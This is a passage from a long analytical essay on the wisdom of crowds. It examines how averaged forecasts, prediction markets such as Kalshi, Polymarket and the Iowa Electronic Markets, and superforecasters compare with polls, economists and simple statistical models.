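The spread of a group's estimates doesn't reveal an error its members share. Among the random groups, Nobre and Fontanari found almost no correlation between how much the members disagreed and how wrong their average was. Every group came from the same pool of students, so this result doesn't show whether recruiting different kinds of people would help.

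### Half a century of economic forecasts

The Survey of Professional Forecasters provides a much larger record. Every quarter the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks a panel of economists to predict US economic indicators for the current quarter and the next four, and the answers go back to 1968. Reia and Fontanari scored 8,650 rounds of the survey, covering ten indicators, and counted how often the average forecast beat the individual economists.

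The group's average beat every member in 1.7% of rounds and most members in 66.8%. For total economic output in current dollars, it beat most members in 73% of forecasts for the current quarter and 66% of forecasts for a year ahead. In one round, 85% of the 39 economists did better than the average because four of the others submitted figures that were far off.

The researchers then replaced the economists with simulated forecasters, whose guesses were equally spread out but centred on the true value. The average of these guesses beat every individual forecaster in 16.3% of rounds and most of them in 99.8%. The researchers conclude that real crowds lack the virtues people credit them with and owe their reputation to selective attention.

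I think the 1.7% is less damning than it looks, and the 16.3% shows why.

 

An average has individual estimates on both sides of it, so at least one of them is usually closer to the truth. Even when n forecasters are unbiased and their errors follow a bell curve, their average beats every one of them only about one time in √n. That is one round in six for the 37 or so economists in a typical round, and one in 28 for a crowd of 787 like the one at Plymouth. As such a crowd grows, its average becomes more accurate but less likely to beat every individual estimate.

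The simulated forecasters are also an unfair comparison, because their guesses centre on the true value, as if they already knew about events that real forecasters couldn't foresee. An economist predicting next year's output can't know that an oil shock or a pandemic is coming, and when one arrives, nearly everyone's forecast is wrong in the same direction. Reia and Fontanari tested whether unbiased, independent forecasters could have produced each round's average, and rejected that hypothesis for 85% of the averages at the usual threshold for statistical significance. They call the forecasts biased, but part of that shared error comes from news that nobody had yet.

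In the same data, the economists' average tended to be further from the truth in rounds where they disagreed more, and disagreement was mostly a sign that the question was hard. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.31 for the current quarter and 0.14 a year ahead.

### The follow-up and the median

Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, extended the work to 15,455 contests on 20 indicators and compared the mean with the median. They also added a statistical rival, a standard method called ARIMA, which extrapolates a series from its own recent past. These are the average errors, as a percentage of the true value:

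| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| The winner of each contest | 15% |
| Median of the economists | 19% |
| Mean of the economists | 20% |
| An economist picked at random | 22% |
| ARIMA | 31% |

The median beat every economist in 2.6% of contests, compared with 1.5% for the mean. It also beat at least half of them every time, whereas the mean beat most of them in only 67% of contests. The median's result is guaranteed, because if the truth lies above the median, everyone who guessed below the median is further away, and the same holds in reverse. Even a median forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten beats half the crowd. The median and mean were almost equally accurate, with the median closer in 50.4% of contests.

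Both the mean and the median came within 5% of the truth in 58% of contests, but about 3% of contests had errors above 100%, which greatly raise the averages in the table. Percentage errors become very large when the true value is close to zero. If the forecast for inflation is 1% and the actual figure is 0.1%, the error is 900%.

The contests also overlap. Each quarter's figure for an indicator appears in five of them, and indicators such as output, employment and consumption tend to move together, so one recession can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once. The 15,455 contests come from about 209 quarterly surveys, so the amount of independent evidence is closer to 209. ARIMA was also a fairly weak comparator because it was fitted to only the previous 12 quarters.

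Siqueira Neto and Fontanari argue that their data also refute the idea that individual errors cancel out. They reason that if errors cancelled, lopsided sets of estimates would have less accurate averages, but they found almost no such relationship (a correlation of 0.03). This argument doesn't seem right, because lopsided errors can still cancel, as they did at Plymouth.

### Choosing before the answer is known

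Someone who needs a forecast has to choose whom to trust before the outcome is known. They can't identify the winner, with the 15% error, in advance, just as no one could identify the prizewinner's guess in advance at Plymouth. Both studies of the economists nonetheless count it against the crowd that a random member has a fair chance of beating it.

Someone can pick a random member of the crowd before the answer is known, but this is a worse choice than the chance of beating the average suggests. When three people guessed the number of sweets in a jar of 85, two of them beat the average, which missed by 25. Those two each missed by 15, but the third missed by 75, so picking one of the three at random would give an average miss of 35. The economists' round with four wild forecasts was similar. Most of the economists beat the average, but anyone picking one at random had about a one in ten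 chance of getting one of the four.

Nobre and Fontanari accept this point about the theorem and write that it has considerable practical importance when nobody knows who the experts are. They object to the further belief that the combined estimate will be accurate.

Averaging the economists' forecasts cut the average error only slightly, from 22% to 20% or 19%. The formula for shared error shows how the gain can be so small. If four-fifths of each economist's squared error is shared by the whole panel, even an infinitely large panel can reduce the typical error by only about 11%.

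The remaining option is to pick individuals with good past records, or give them more weight. Economists and statisticians have studied this for half a century under the name "forecast combination".

### Combining forecasting methods

Clemen's *Combining forecasts* (1989) listed more than 200 works on combining forecasts and called the results "virtually unanimous" in finding that it improves accuracy. A commentary published alongside it, *Combining forecasts: The end of the beginning or the beginning of the end?* (1989), described the same literature more cautiously, as showing "consistent but modest gains" under conditions that researchers had not defined well.

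Neither description is based on every combination that was tried. Clemen called the review a catalogue, and a catalogue of published work will miss failed combinations that nobody wrote up. Some of the agreement is also guaranteed, since the squared error of an averaged forecast is never larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts. Clemen recounts an early case in which the psychologist Kate Gordon reported, in 1924, that averaging people's rankings of weights brought them closer to the true order. After about twenty years of debate, researchers concluded that the effect was statistical rather than psychological, though it was still a good reason to average the rankings.

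Forecasting competitions avoid the problem of missing failures, because the organisers fix the questions in advance and score every entry. The first M competition, organised by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis in the early 1980s, covered 1,001 economic time series. Two entries combined other methods. Clemen reports that both did well against the individual methods across most kinds of series, and that the simple average was the better of the two. *Averages of Forecasts*, a follow-up by Makridakis and Robert Winkler, found that as the average included more methods, accuracy improved and the choice of methods mattered less.

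In the fourth competition, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) found that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. This favors combining, but how strongly depends on the share of combinations among the lower-ranked methods. The review *Forecast combinations* reports that in the same competition a plain average ranked third on yearly series, and the median of four simple models ranked sixth overall for single-number forecasts.

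Combining forecasts with equal weights is often more accurate than weighting them by past performance, although performance weights should do better in theory. Researchers call this the forecast combination puzzle. In 1969 John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the weights that minimise the expected squared error of a combination, given how large each forecast's errors are and how strongly they are correlated. In practice people have to estimate those quantities from past errors, and the estimates are often too poor for the weights to improve on equal ones. Clemen notes that in an early test by Paul Newbold and Granger, weights that relied on estimated correlations performed badly.

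*Forecast combinations* also explains when averaging is unlikely to help. Forecasters usually work from overlapping information with similar methods, so their errors tend to fall on the same side of the truth. When they do, a few forecasts provide most of the benefit. One study that Clemen cites found that most of the improvement came from the first two or three forecasts, and another recommended consulting between 6 and 20 forecasters.

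Most forecasters in a crowd can also do worse than they would have by giving every outcome the same probability. In the sixth M competition, teams gave probabilities that each of 100 stocks and funds would finish the month in the top fifth by return, the next fifth, and so on. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) compares them with a benchmark that gave every asset a 20% chance of landing in each fifth. Of the 163 teams that took part from the start, only 38 beat this benchmark over the whole year. Because the scoring rule averages squared errors, the mean of all 163 forecasts would score at least as well as the teams did on average, but it wouldn't necessarily beat the benchmark.

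Three teams beat the benchmark in all 12 months. If every team had an even chance each month, an average of only 0.04 teams out of 163 would do this. Such luck is therefore a poor explanation, although many teams left old forecasts unchanged for months, so their monthly results are less independent.

### A crowd of 376 and 1,200 claims

The largest recent dataset of this kind covers general knowledge. In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) asked each of 376 people online for the probability that each of 1,200 claims was true, which produced 451,200 ratings. One claim was that a company had made the first handheld digital calculator in the 1960s. Half the claims were true, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

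| Method | Share of claims judged correctly |
|---|---|
| One person picked at random | about 62% |
| Majority vote, ten or more people | about 70% |
| Average of 100 people's probabilities | about 75% |
| Average after converting probabilities to log-odds | about 77% |
| Same, after correcting each person's over- or underconfidence | about 82% |

A majority vote is clearly more accurate than one person, but its accuracy levels off at about 70% as more people vote. If each person had an independent 62% chance of being right about every claim, a vote among 101 people would be right about 99% of the time. Real votes fall short of this because most people are wrong about many claims, and adding voters only makes the majority more likely to be wrong on those claims.

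Averaging probabilities beats voting because it lets confident people count for more. Averaging log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), gives even more weight to answers near 0% or 100%. For the last row of the table, the researchers used 600 claims to learn how far to trust each person's stated confidence, then tested the result on the other 600. They also built a statistical model that estimated each person's reliability without seeing any correct answers, and it reached about 83% accuracy. These results support weighting more strongly than the forecast combination puzzle would suggest, probably because each person had answered hundreds of similar questions. People who forecast rare events don't have a record like this from which to calculate weights.

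These percentages depend on the choice of claims, and the crowd of 376 would have looked less accurate on a collection with more trick claims. Shermer mentions that the studio audience of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* was right 91% of the time, compared with 65% for the "experts" whom contestants consulted, but adds that contestants tended to ask the audience about easier questions.

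### When people see each other's answers

All this assumes that people answer separately. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues let people revise their estimates after seeing others' estimates. The answers became more alike, but the group's combined estimate did not become more accurate.

The diversity prediction theorem helps show what was lost. Suppose the three people with the jar of 120 sweets learn that their average is 110, and each moves halfway towards it. Their guesses become 90, 105 and 135. The average is still 110, which misses by 10, but the variance falls from 1,400 to 350 and the average squared individual error falls from 1,500 to 450. The individuals are much more accurate, so the crowd's advantage over them has shrunk. The crowd itself is no more accurate than before, so anyone who treats the narrower spread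 as a sign of certainty will be misled.

The group's estimate becomes less accurate if they follow a confident person instead of the average. If the other two move halfway towards the person who said 160, the guesses become 115, 130 and 160. The average rises to 135 and misses by 15 instead of 10, even though the average squared individual error has fallen to 575. Each of the two who moved can truthfully report that listening to the others improved their guess.

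## Prediction markets, their famous hits and their full records

Traders in a prediction market learn about each other's opinions from the price, which they can see at all times. The price need not equal the traders' average opinion, but people can still read it as a probability if contracts that trade at 70 cents pay out about 70% of the time. Anyone with an exchange's records can check whether they do.

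Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, checked 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, a larger exchange that runs on a blockchain. Le fitted this equation to different kinds of contract:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price.

If a is 0 and b is 1, the price equals the probability. If b is above 1, prices sit too close to 50%, so favorites win more often than their prices imply. For Kalshi's political contracts about a week before closing, b was 1.83, which turns 70 cents into a chance of about 83%. For weather contracts in their last hour, b was 0.69, and the same 70 cents meant about 64%. (Both conversions leave out a.)

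The figure for politics is less reliable than one would expect from the number of trades, because thousands of political contracts depend on the same few elections. Le also estimates that about half of the variation in b between kinds of contract is noise.

Even a well-calibrated market can have misleading prices at certain times or for certain products. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) examines 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of sports matches. Prices matched how often teams won in the middle of a contract's life but departed sharply from it near the end. Parlays, which pay only if several teams all win, cost more than the prices of the separate bets implied, and the markup grew with the number of teams.

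### What a 93% accuracy rate can hide

Suppose an exchange settles 1,000 contracts. In 900 of them the result was hardly in doubt, and the side priced above 50 cents won 98% of the time. The other 100 were contested, and the favored side won half the time. The exchange got 882 + 50 = 932 right, so it can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 93.2%, although its prices did no better than a coin flip on the contested contracts. If it had listed another 9,000 easy contracts, the rate would have been 97.5%.

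The Brier score doesn't solve this. If the easy contracts trade at 98 cents on the favored side and the contested ones at 50 cents, the average score is 0.043. *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports a score of 0.0581 for Polymarket, based on about 90,000 predictions taken 12 hours before each contract resolved. It quotes a comment that anything below 0.1 is "great" and that sports betting lines usually score between 0.18 and 0.22.

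Sports leagues try to keep their matches close, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives every favorite a 60% chance will average a Brier score of 0.24. Many political or economic questions, by contrast, are nearly settled twelve hours before they resolve. The easiest way to lower the average is to list more such questions or to split one question into many. A race with 20 candidates can become 20 contracts, 19 of which must resolve "no". Someone who knows nothing about the race and prices each contract at 5 cents scores 0.0475 and is on the right side of 50 cents 95% of the time.

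The 12-hour mark can also depend on hindsight. If a contract asks whether a minister will resign by December, a resignation in June ends it early, and traders could not have known 12 hours beforehand that it was about to end.

None of this shows that Polymarket's prices were poor. The score of 0.0581 would be informative if compared with the score of another forecast made at the same times on the same 90,000 predictions.

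### The Iowa markets against the polls

For many years the main evidence that markets forecast well came from the Iowa Electronic Markets. The University of Iowa opened them in 1988, and nobody may invest more than $500. In the vote-share market, a contract on a candidate who wins 44% of the vote pays 44 cents, so the price is a forecast of the vote. In the winner-take-all market, a contract pays a dollar if the candidate wins the popular vote and nothing otherwise.

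*Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compares 964 national polls from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with the market's vote-share price at midnight on each poll's last day of interviews. The price was closer to the final two-party split 74% of the time. Its average error was 1.82 percentage points, compared with 3.37 for the polls. More than 100 days before the election, the average error was 2.65 points for the market and 4.49 for the polls. Averaging the five latest polls hardly helped, since the market was still closer 71% of the time.

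The three authors were directors of the market, but nobody disputes their numbers. The political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien disputed the comparison between polls and prices. A poll in May measures how people would vote in May, while a price in May is a forecast for November. Early leads tend to shrink, so a sensible forecaster wouldn't read a 60–40 poll lead in May as a prediction of a 60–40 result.

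Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, therefore turned each poll into a forecast. For every day from 200 days before an election to the last, they calculated how polls on that day had related to the result in earlier elections, going back to 1952. The equation was

expected vote − 50 = α + β × (poll − 50).

The β was below 0.4 at the start of the campaign and about 0.8 at the end. With a β of 0.4 and no other correction, a party polling at 60% is forecast to get 54%. The α mostly corrected for early polls' tendency to underrate the party in power. Each forecast used only earlier elections (for 1988, those up to 1984), so no result influenced its own forecast.

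These are the average errors in percentage points:

| Election | Market price | Latest poll as published | Latest poll, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 3.93 | 5.55 | 2.86 |
| 1992 | 5.68 | 7.06 | 4.21 |
| 1996 | 1.01 | 5.32 | 1.76 |
| 2000 | 0.84 | 3.08 | 1.16 |
| 2004 | 0.89 | 1.52 | 0.79 |
| All five | 2.41 | 4.46 | 2.13 |

(The errors of the market and the raw polls are larger here than in Berg and colleagues' paper because Erikson and Wlezien counted days instead of polls. Polls are scarce in the early months, when errors are largest.)

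The market was more accurate than the raw polls in all five elections, but less accurate than the adjusted polls in three. The adjusted polls were closer to the result on 55% of days, and on 63% when Erikson and Wlezien averaged them over a week. So the market's advantage over the raw polls came from traders allowing for the way leads fade, which a simple equation could also do.

The winner-take-all market did much worse. Erikson and Wlezien converted the adjusted polls into a probability that the incumbent party would win, and on 87% of days that probability was closer to the outcome than the market price was. More than 90 days before an election, the price stayed near 50 cents however lopsided the polls were. Buying whichever contract the polls suggested was underpriced would have earned a 15% profit. Le found that prices of political contracts on much larger exchanges were also too close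 to 50%.

When Erikson and Wlezien adjusted the prices as well as the polls, the polls still came closer on 64% of days. The small number of elections is a more serious problem. The test for the vote-share market gives odds of less than 1 in 10,000 that the polls' advantage is luck, but, as they point out, it treats hundreds of days from five elections as if they were separate events. A three-to-two split between elections could easily be chance, and only four elections had a winner-take-all market.

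Berg and colleagues had given three reasons for using raw polls: they wanted the result to apply to fields without a long history of polls from which to build an adjustment, they saw no agreement on which adjustment was best, and raw polls are what the public sees. The first reason is a good one, since someone forecasting a kind of event that has never been polled before can't look up how leads have faded since 1952. But a comparison with raw polls shows only that a market beats a naive reading of the available data, which is a much weaker claim than the one that spread. Few people who cite the result to show that traders know something extra would treat a poll in May as a forecast for November.

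*Scientific American* published *When Markets Beat the Polls* (Stix, 2008), an article on the Iowa Electronic Markets, in March 2008, shortly before Erikson and Wlezien's paper appeared. In 2026 the law firm Katten (2026) still cited Berg and colleagues among studies showing that markets are more accurate than "polls or expert opinions", although their paper compared the Iowa markets only with polls.

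The dispute has no clear winner. According to Andrew Gelman's blog (2008), the economist Justin Wolfers made a friendly bet with Erikson that markets would beat even adjusted polls once the two could be compared across about 100 state contests instead of four national ones. A later paper, *Prediction markets vs polls*, found that markets beat polls in the 2008 and 2012 elections and that adjusting the polls made them, if anything, worse. In *Markets vs. polls as election predictors* (2012), Erikson and Wlezien found that US betting markets predicted presidential elections far better before opinion polls existed than afterwards.

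### Markets inside companies

In 2008, a group of 22 economists, including Kenneth Arrow and several other Nobel laureates, published a call in the journal *Science* for looser rules on prediction markets. Part of their evidence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Markets Get a Lot Wrong, and One Thing Right* (2026), was that market prices could improve on "official corporate experts' forecasts of printer sales".

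In the late 1990s, Kay-Yut Chen of Hewlett-Packard and the economist Charles Plott had small groups of the company's employees trade contracts on its future printer sales. The trading firm Keyrock writes in *Prediction Markets* (2026) that the market "beat the company's official forecasts 75% of the time", which was six forecasts out of eight. If the market and the official forecasters had been equally accurate, the market would have won at least six of eight about 14% of the time. The result was a good reason to run a larger trial, but the percentage hides how small this one was.

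Cowgill and Zitzewitz's *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015) draws on much more data, from markets at Google, Ford and a third firm, identified in a 2013 draft as Koch Industries. Corporate markets have few traders and weak incentives, and employees may want a particular answer. The markets still improved on the experts' forecasts at all three firms. In the best case, they cut the mean squared error by 25%, which reduces the typical error by about 13%.

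The markets also had biases. An earlier study of Google, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), found that prices were too optimistic, and more so on days when Google's shares were rising. Newly hired employees tended to take the optimistic side.

Information Transfer Economics (2015) reports that Robin Hanson, an early advocate of prediction markets, remarked in an online discussion of the 2015 paper that the companies had since closed their markets. The closures aren't evidence that the forecasts were bad, since managers can drop an accurate tool because it takes up time or embarrasses someone whose project is late. But they do matter to whether corporate markets "work", if working includes somebody using the forecasts.

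The magazine Asterisk (2026) notes that the prediction market trials at Google, Microsoft, the CIA and elsewhere in the US intelligence community were all small. Nobody knows how many other companies tried a market and never reported it. Firms whose markets failed have little reason to give economists their data, so the published trials probably look better than the average trial.

### How much better than a simple rule?

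*Prediction without Markets* (Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves, Duncan Watts and David Pennock, 2010) examined how large the markets' advantage was, a question most earlier work had skipped. It compared markets with polls and simple statistical models on thousands of sports matches and film releases.

"Prediction Without Markets" compares forecasts of American football games from the 2008 season, including those from betting markets, polls and simple statistical models. The polls asked people for the home team's chances before each game. The simplest model always gave the home team a 58% chance, because home teams win about 58% of games. The Las Vegas betting market produced the best forecasts, but they were only about three percentage points more accurate than that model's. Two or three pieces of information, such as home advantage and recent results, were enough to reach nearly all the accuracy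 that any method achieved.

The markets did outperform the simple models, but by a margin that might not justify the cost of setting one up. It is harder to say how far this result extends beyond sport and films. Football produces hundreds of similar games, which is ideal for a simple model, and its results involve a lot of luck, which limits how accurate any forecast can be. For a political crisis with no close precedent, a model may have no relevant data, but there is also no long record showing that markets forecast such events well.

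### The 2024 presidential election

Polymarket became famous in 2024, when its traders put Donald Trump ahead during the autumn while the leading poll-based forecasts called the race a toss-up, and Trump won. Polymarket and Kalshi gained a "near-infallible reputation" for forecasting every state correctly (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*).

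The most detailed scores are in Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, for which Kalshi supplied trading data. They took each forecaster's daily probabilities from 7 October to 5 November and averaged the Brier scores. The last column below shows roughly what the same forecasts would have scored if Kamala Harris had won:

| Forecaster | Average chance for Trump | Brier score | Score if Harris had won |
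|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 59.5% | 0.166 | 0.35 |
| Kalshi | 57% | 0.185 | 0.33 |
| PredictIt (limit of $850 per contract) | 53% | 0.219 | 0.28 |
| Silver Bulletin | 50–51% | 0.241 | 0.26 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 50–51% | 0.252 | 0.25 |
| The Economist | 50–51% | 0.252 | 0.25 |

Every market beat every poll-based model, but the order would have been reversed if the other candidate had won. The average covers 30 days but only one election. Polymarket's traders gave the actual outcome a probability about 1.2 times as high as the models did, so the result should multiply the odds that the market was the better forecaster by about 1.2. Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* consistently held both that the platform deserved congratulations for its election night and that its price had been wrong.

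Saiegh, in *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, reports that probabilities derived from options on the S&P 500 share index beat both the polls and the prediction markets.

Crane and Strumpf also report that betting on any of the three models against Kalshi's price would have lost between 92 and 100 cents of every dollar staked on the national race. This result adds little independent evidence, because the models were less confident in Trump than Kalshi's traders, so anyone who trusted them bought Harris contracts, which became worthless.

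Across the seven battleground states, Polymarket scored 0.167, Kalshi 0.182, The Economist 0.213 and FiveThirtyEight 0.230. But Trump won all seven, and states tend to share polling errors. In 19 Senate races, the two exchanges scored 0.090 and FiveThirtyEight 0.094, nearly a tie. In 24 House districts, FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192 and Kalshi 0.241.

Crane and Strumpf attribute the House result to the small amount of money at stake in those contracts, which opened six days before the election and drew only $236,000. They may well be right, although they considered the markets generally accurate and needed to explain the exception. Sethi, Seager and colleagues, in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, also found that no model beat the market on the main 2024 contract, but some clearly beat it in less visible races.

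The claim about every state is doubtful, at least for Kalshi. According to the newsletter Tangle, Kalshi's traders thought Harris would win Michigan. In Crane and Strumpf's data, Kalshi's average score there was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 a constant 50% forecast would have scored. Most states were never in doubt, as was also true in 2012, when Nate Silver called all 50 correctly.

### The French trader

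During October, a French trader known as Théo built up a large bet on Trump. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* puts it at $42 million across four accounts. At one point he held more than 20% of all the contracts that paid out if Trump won, while the largest holder of Harris contracts had 7%.

Before the election, commentators suspected that somebody was manipulating the price. Afterwards, Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) pointed to Théo's profit of almost $50 million and argued that his bets had made the market more accurate. Théo told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had commissioned private polls asking people how they expected their neighbors to vote. If so, his bets brought new information to the market, as advocates say large bets should.

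Théo's winning bet doesn't show whether he had better information, because an overconfident gambler with no information would have made the same profit on it. Either way, the episode is a poor example of the wisdom of crowds. Trump's price averaged 2.4 cents higher on Polymarket than on Kalshi during the last month, which is why Polymarket scored better. Crane and Strumpf decline to estimate how much of that gap Théo caused.

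Such concentration seems to be normal. On Kalshi in 2024, people with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) found that 1% of accounts made 68% of Polymarket's midterm bets. Crane and Strumpf argue that this concentration produces good prices, since experienced traders with money at stake correct everyone else's mistakes. On Kalshi, which way these active traders bet was unrelated to the politics of the areas they lived in. If Crane and Strumpf are right, we can learn little from a market's success about the value of averaging many people's opinions.

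### More than 2,500 contracts

Clinton and Huang, two Vanderbilt University researchers, looked beyond the presidential race in *Prediction Markets?*, a working paper first posted in December 2025. They analyzed over 2,500 political markets on four exchanges in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of PredictIt's markets pointed to the right outcome, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's.

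News reports presented this as a ranking of the exchanges, with the most famous one last. But these are headline accuracy rates too, and they depend on what each exchange lists. Suppose two exchanges are equally good: on both, 90% of contracts on who will win an election point the right way, as do 55% of contracts on oddities such as which words a candidate will use in a speech. If the oddities make up 10% of one exchange's contracts and 70% of the other's, their accuracy rates will be 86.5% and 65.5%.

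Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) explains that Polymarket had the most niche contracts, and that these were the least accurate. Once Clinton and Huang allowed for the type of contract, Kalshi and Polymarket did not differ significantly in accuracy, though PredictIt was still more accurate than both. Contracts with more trading were no more accurate than others of the same type, which is hard to reconcile with the common explanation that more money makes prices more accurate.

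A Kalshi spokesman told DL News that the study "completely misunderstands prediction markets", that the right measure is calibration, and that Kalshi is almost perfectly calibrated. Calibration is a reasonable measure, and Clinton and Huang's percentages do ignore the difference between a 51-cent price and a 99-cent one. But an exchange can be well calibrated and still useless, like the forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" every day. Le found that 38.1% of Kalshi's contracts up to the end of 2025 resolved "yes", so an exchange that priced every one of them at 38 cents would have been almost perfectly calibrated.

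Clinton replied that the paper wasn't mainly about accuracy. Its main finding was that prices for the same event differed between exchanges and that their daily changes were largely unrelated, as if traders were reacting to each other instead of to the news. On 62 of the 65 days before the election, the prices of a Trump contract and a Harris contract didn't add up to a dollar, though many of those gaps may have been too small to profit from after fees. Crane and Strumpf report that Kalshi's and Polymarket's presidential prices tracked each other closely. Both findings can be true, since two prices can stay within a few cents of each other for a month even if their daily changes are unrelated.

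### The 2026 midterms

The day after the US midterm elections of November 2026, Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, reported for a Fox station that markets had largely beaten late polls in "several key races". Laidlaw (2026), in *As polls faltered, prediction markets knew a blue wave was coming*, went further, writing that traders had been right "from the start".

The *New York Times* statistically compared the markets with election forecasts, which are a fairer comparison than raw polls because forecasts already adjust the polls. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes its conclusion that for most of the race the markets "performed no better than election forecasts", but that they did better close to the election, when polls and forecasts were out of date. Prices can respond within minutes to news that pollsters have not had time to measure,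 but this advantage is less useful to someone who needs a forecast months before the election.

In the Iowa results, by contrast, the market was weakest early in the campaign and had only caught up with the adjusted polls by the end. Iowa's traders bet small sums, and modern exchanges may be better in the final days.

### Misses

Critics had also collected misses before the midterms. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal* on surprises in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. In Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor in August, both exchanges gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance, but David Crowley won by less than half a percentage point. Grigera Naón adds that traders gave Spencer Pratt about a 75% chance of getting through the Los Angeles mayoral primary and Thomas Massie a similar chance of winning a congressional primary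 in Kentucky, and both lost.

One of Kalshi's founders replied that "5% is not 0%". This is correct, but it would be correct after any miss, so it can't be the whole defense. If candidates priced at 95 cents won only 85% of the time, a loss would be three times as likely as in a calibrated market, so Hong's defeat is some evidence against the market. The polls had also predicted an easy win for Hong, so the traders probably shared the pollsters' error.

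Losses at 75 cents are much weaker evidence. If candidates at that price really win 65% of the time, a loss is only 1.4 times as likely as the price implies. The two most famous misses, the Brexit vote and Trump's victory in 2016, belong in this group if the underdog's price was around 25 cents. If prices are right, a 25-cent underdog wins one time in four, so 40 such contests should produce about ten upsets. If there were none, the prices would have been badly wrong.

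Testing whether market prices exaggerate the favorite's chances requires counting the contests the favorite won, not only the upsets. When Le did this for political contracts up to the end of 2025, favorites won more often than their prices implied. These markets were therefore underconfident, the opposite of what someone might conclude from Brexit and Trump alone.

An exchange can also make its record look better by deleting posts about forecasts that missed. Polymarket posted on X that Hong had a 96% chance of winning, and Grigera Naón reports that it deleted the post after Hong lost. Researchers can still get the trading data, but someone reading the company's posts will see the forecasts that came true and not this one.

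### Central banks

Central bank decisions are among the easiest questions to score, because they come on a schedule and have few possible outcomes. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper that found a "zero-error rate" for Kalshi on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Over the same period, professional forecasters were wrong about only one meeting, when the Fed moved rates by more than many of them expected. For inflation and unemployment figures, where a forecast can be wrong by any amount, Kalshi's errors were "almost the same" as those of Bloomberg's consensus of economists.

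In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, compared its superforecasters with Polymarket on central bank decisions that both had forecast. The superforecasters averaged 0.102 and Polymarket 0.126, where lower is better. Good Judgment sells those forecasts and chose a subject on which its forecasters have a strong record, so this is one more comparison that the winner published. But Good Judgment scored both sides on the same questions, and there is no such comparison behind Polymarket's 0.0581 or the story of election night.

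## Superforecasters and the claim that they beat intelligence analysts

The superforecasters whom Good Judgment compared with Polymarket got their name from a tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone et al., 2015) traces the tournament to a National Academy of Sciences report that urged the agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts.

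Five university teams entered the competition. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a team could use any mix of methods, and the best Brier score won. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) report in *Superforecasting* that the whole program involved more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions.

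One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012, and another was whether Turkey would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before April 2013. The first two years had 199 scored questions. According to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), the organisers picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%.

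As in the M competitions, the organisers scored every entry, so no team could leave out its failures. According to the project's own summary, quoted by Kokotajlo, its combined forecasts beat an official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and beat rival teams by 30% to 70%. IARPA then stopped funding the other four teams, as Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports, so the contest between universities lasted only two years.

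### Training and teams

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that the project also ran inside the tournament. The project recruited participants through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth, and asked for a bachelor's degree and about two hours of tests. Most recruits were American men, their average age was 36, and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training. Anyone who forecast enough questions got $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy.

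At the start of the first year, the project randomly assigned 2,246 people to 12 groups. Some took a 45-minute lesson in probability that taught them to check how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Others took a lesson in imagining scenarios, and the rest took no lesson. Within each of these three conditions, some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, some discussed the questions in online teams, and some traded in a prediction market.

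These are average scores from the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month. They use Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2. A forecaster who gave equal odds to every outcome would have scored about 0.53 on that year's questions.

| Group | Forecasts from the first week | From the middle two weeks | From the last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
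| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

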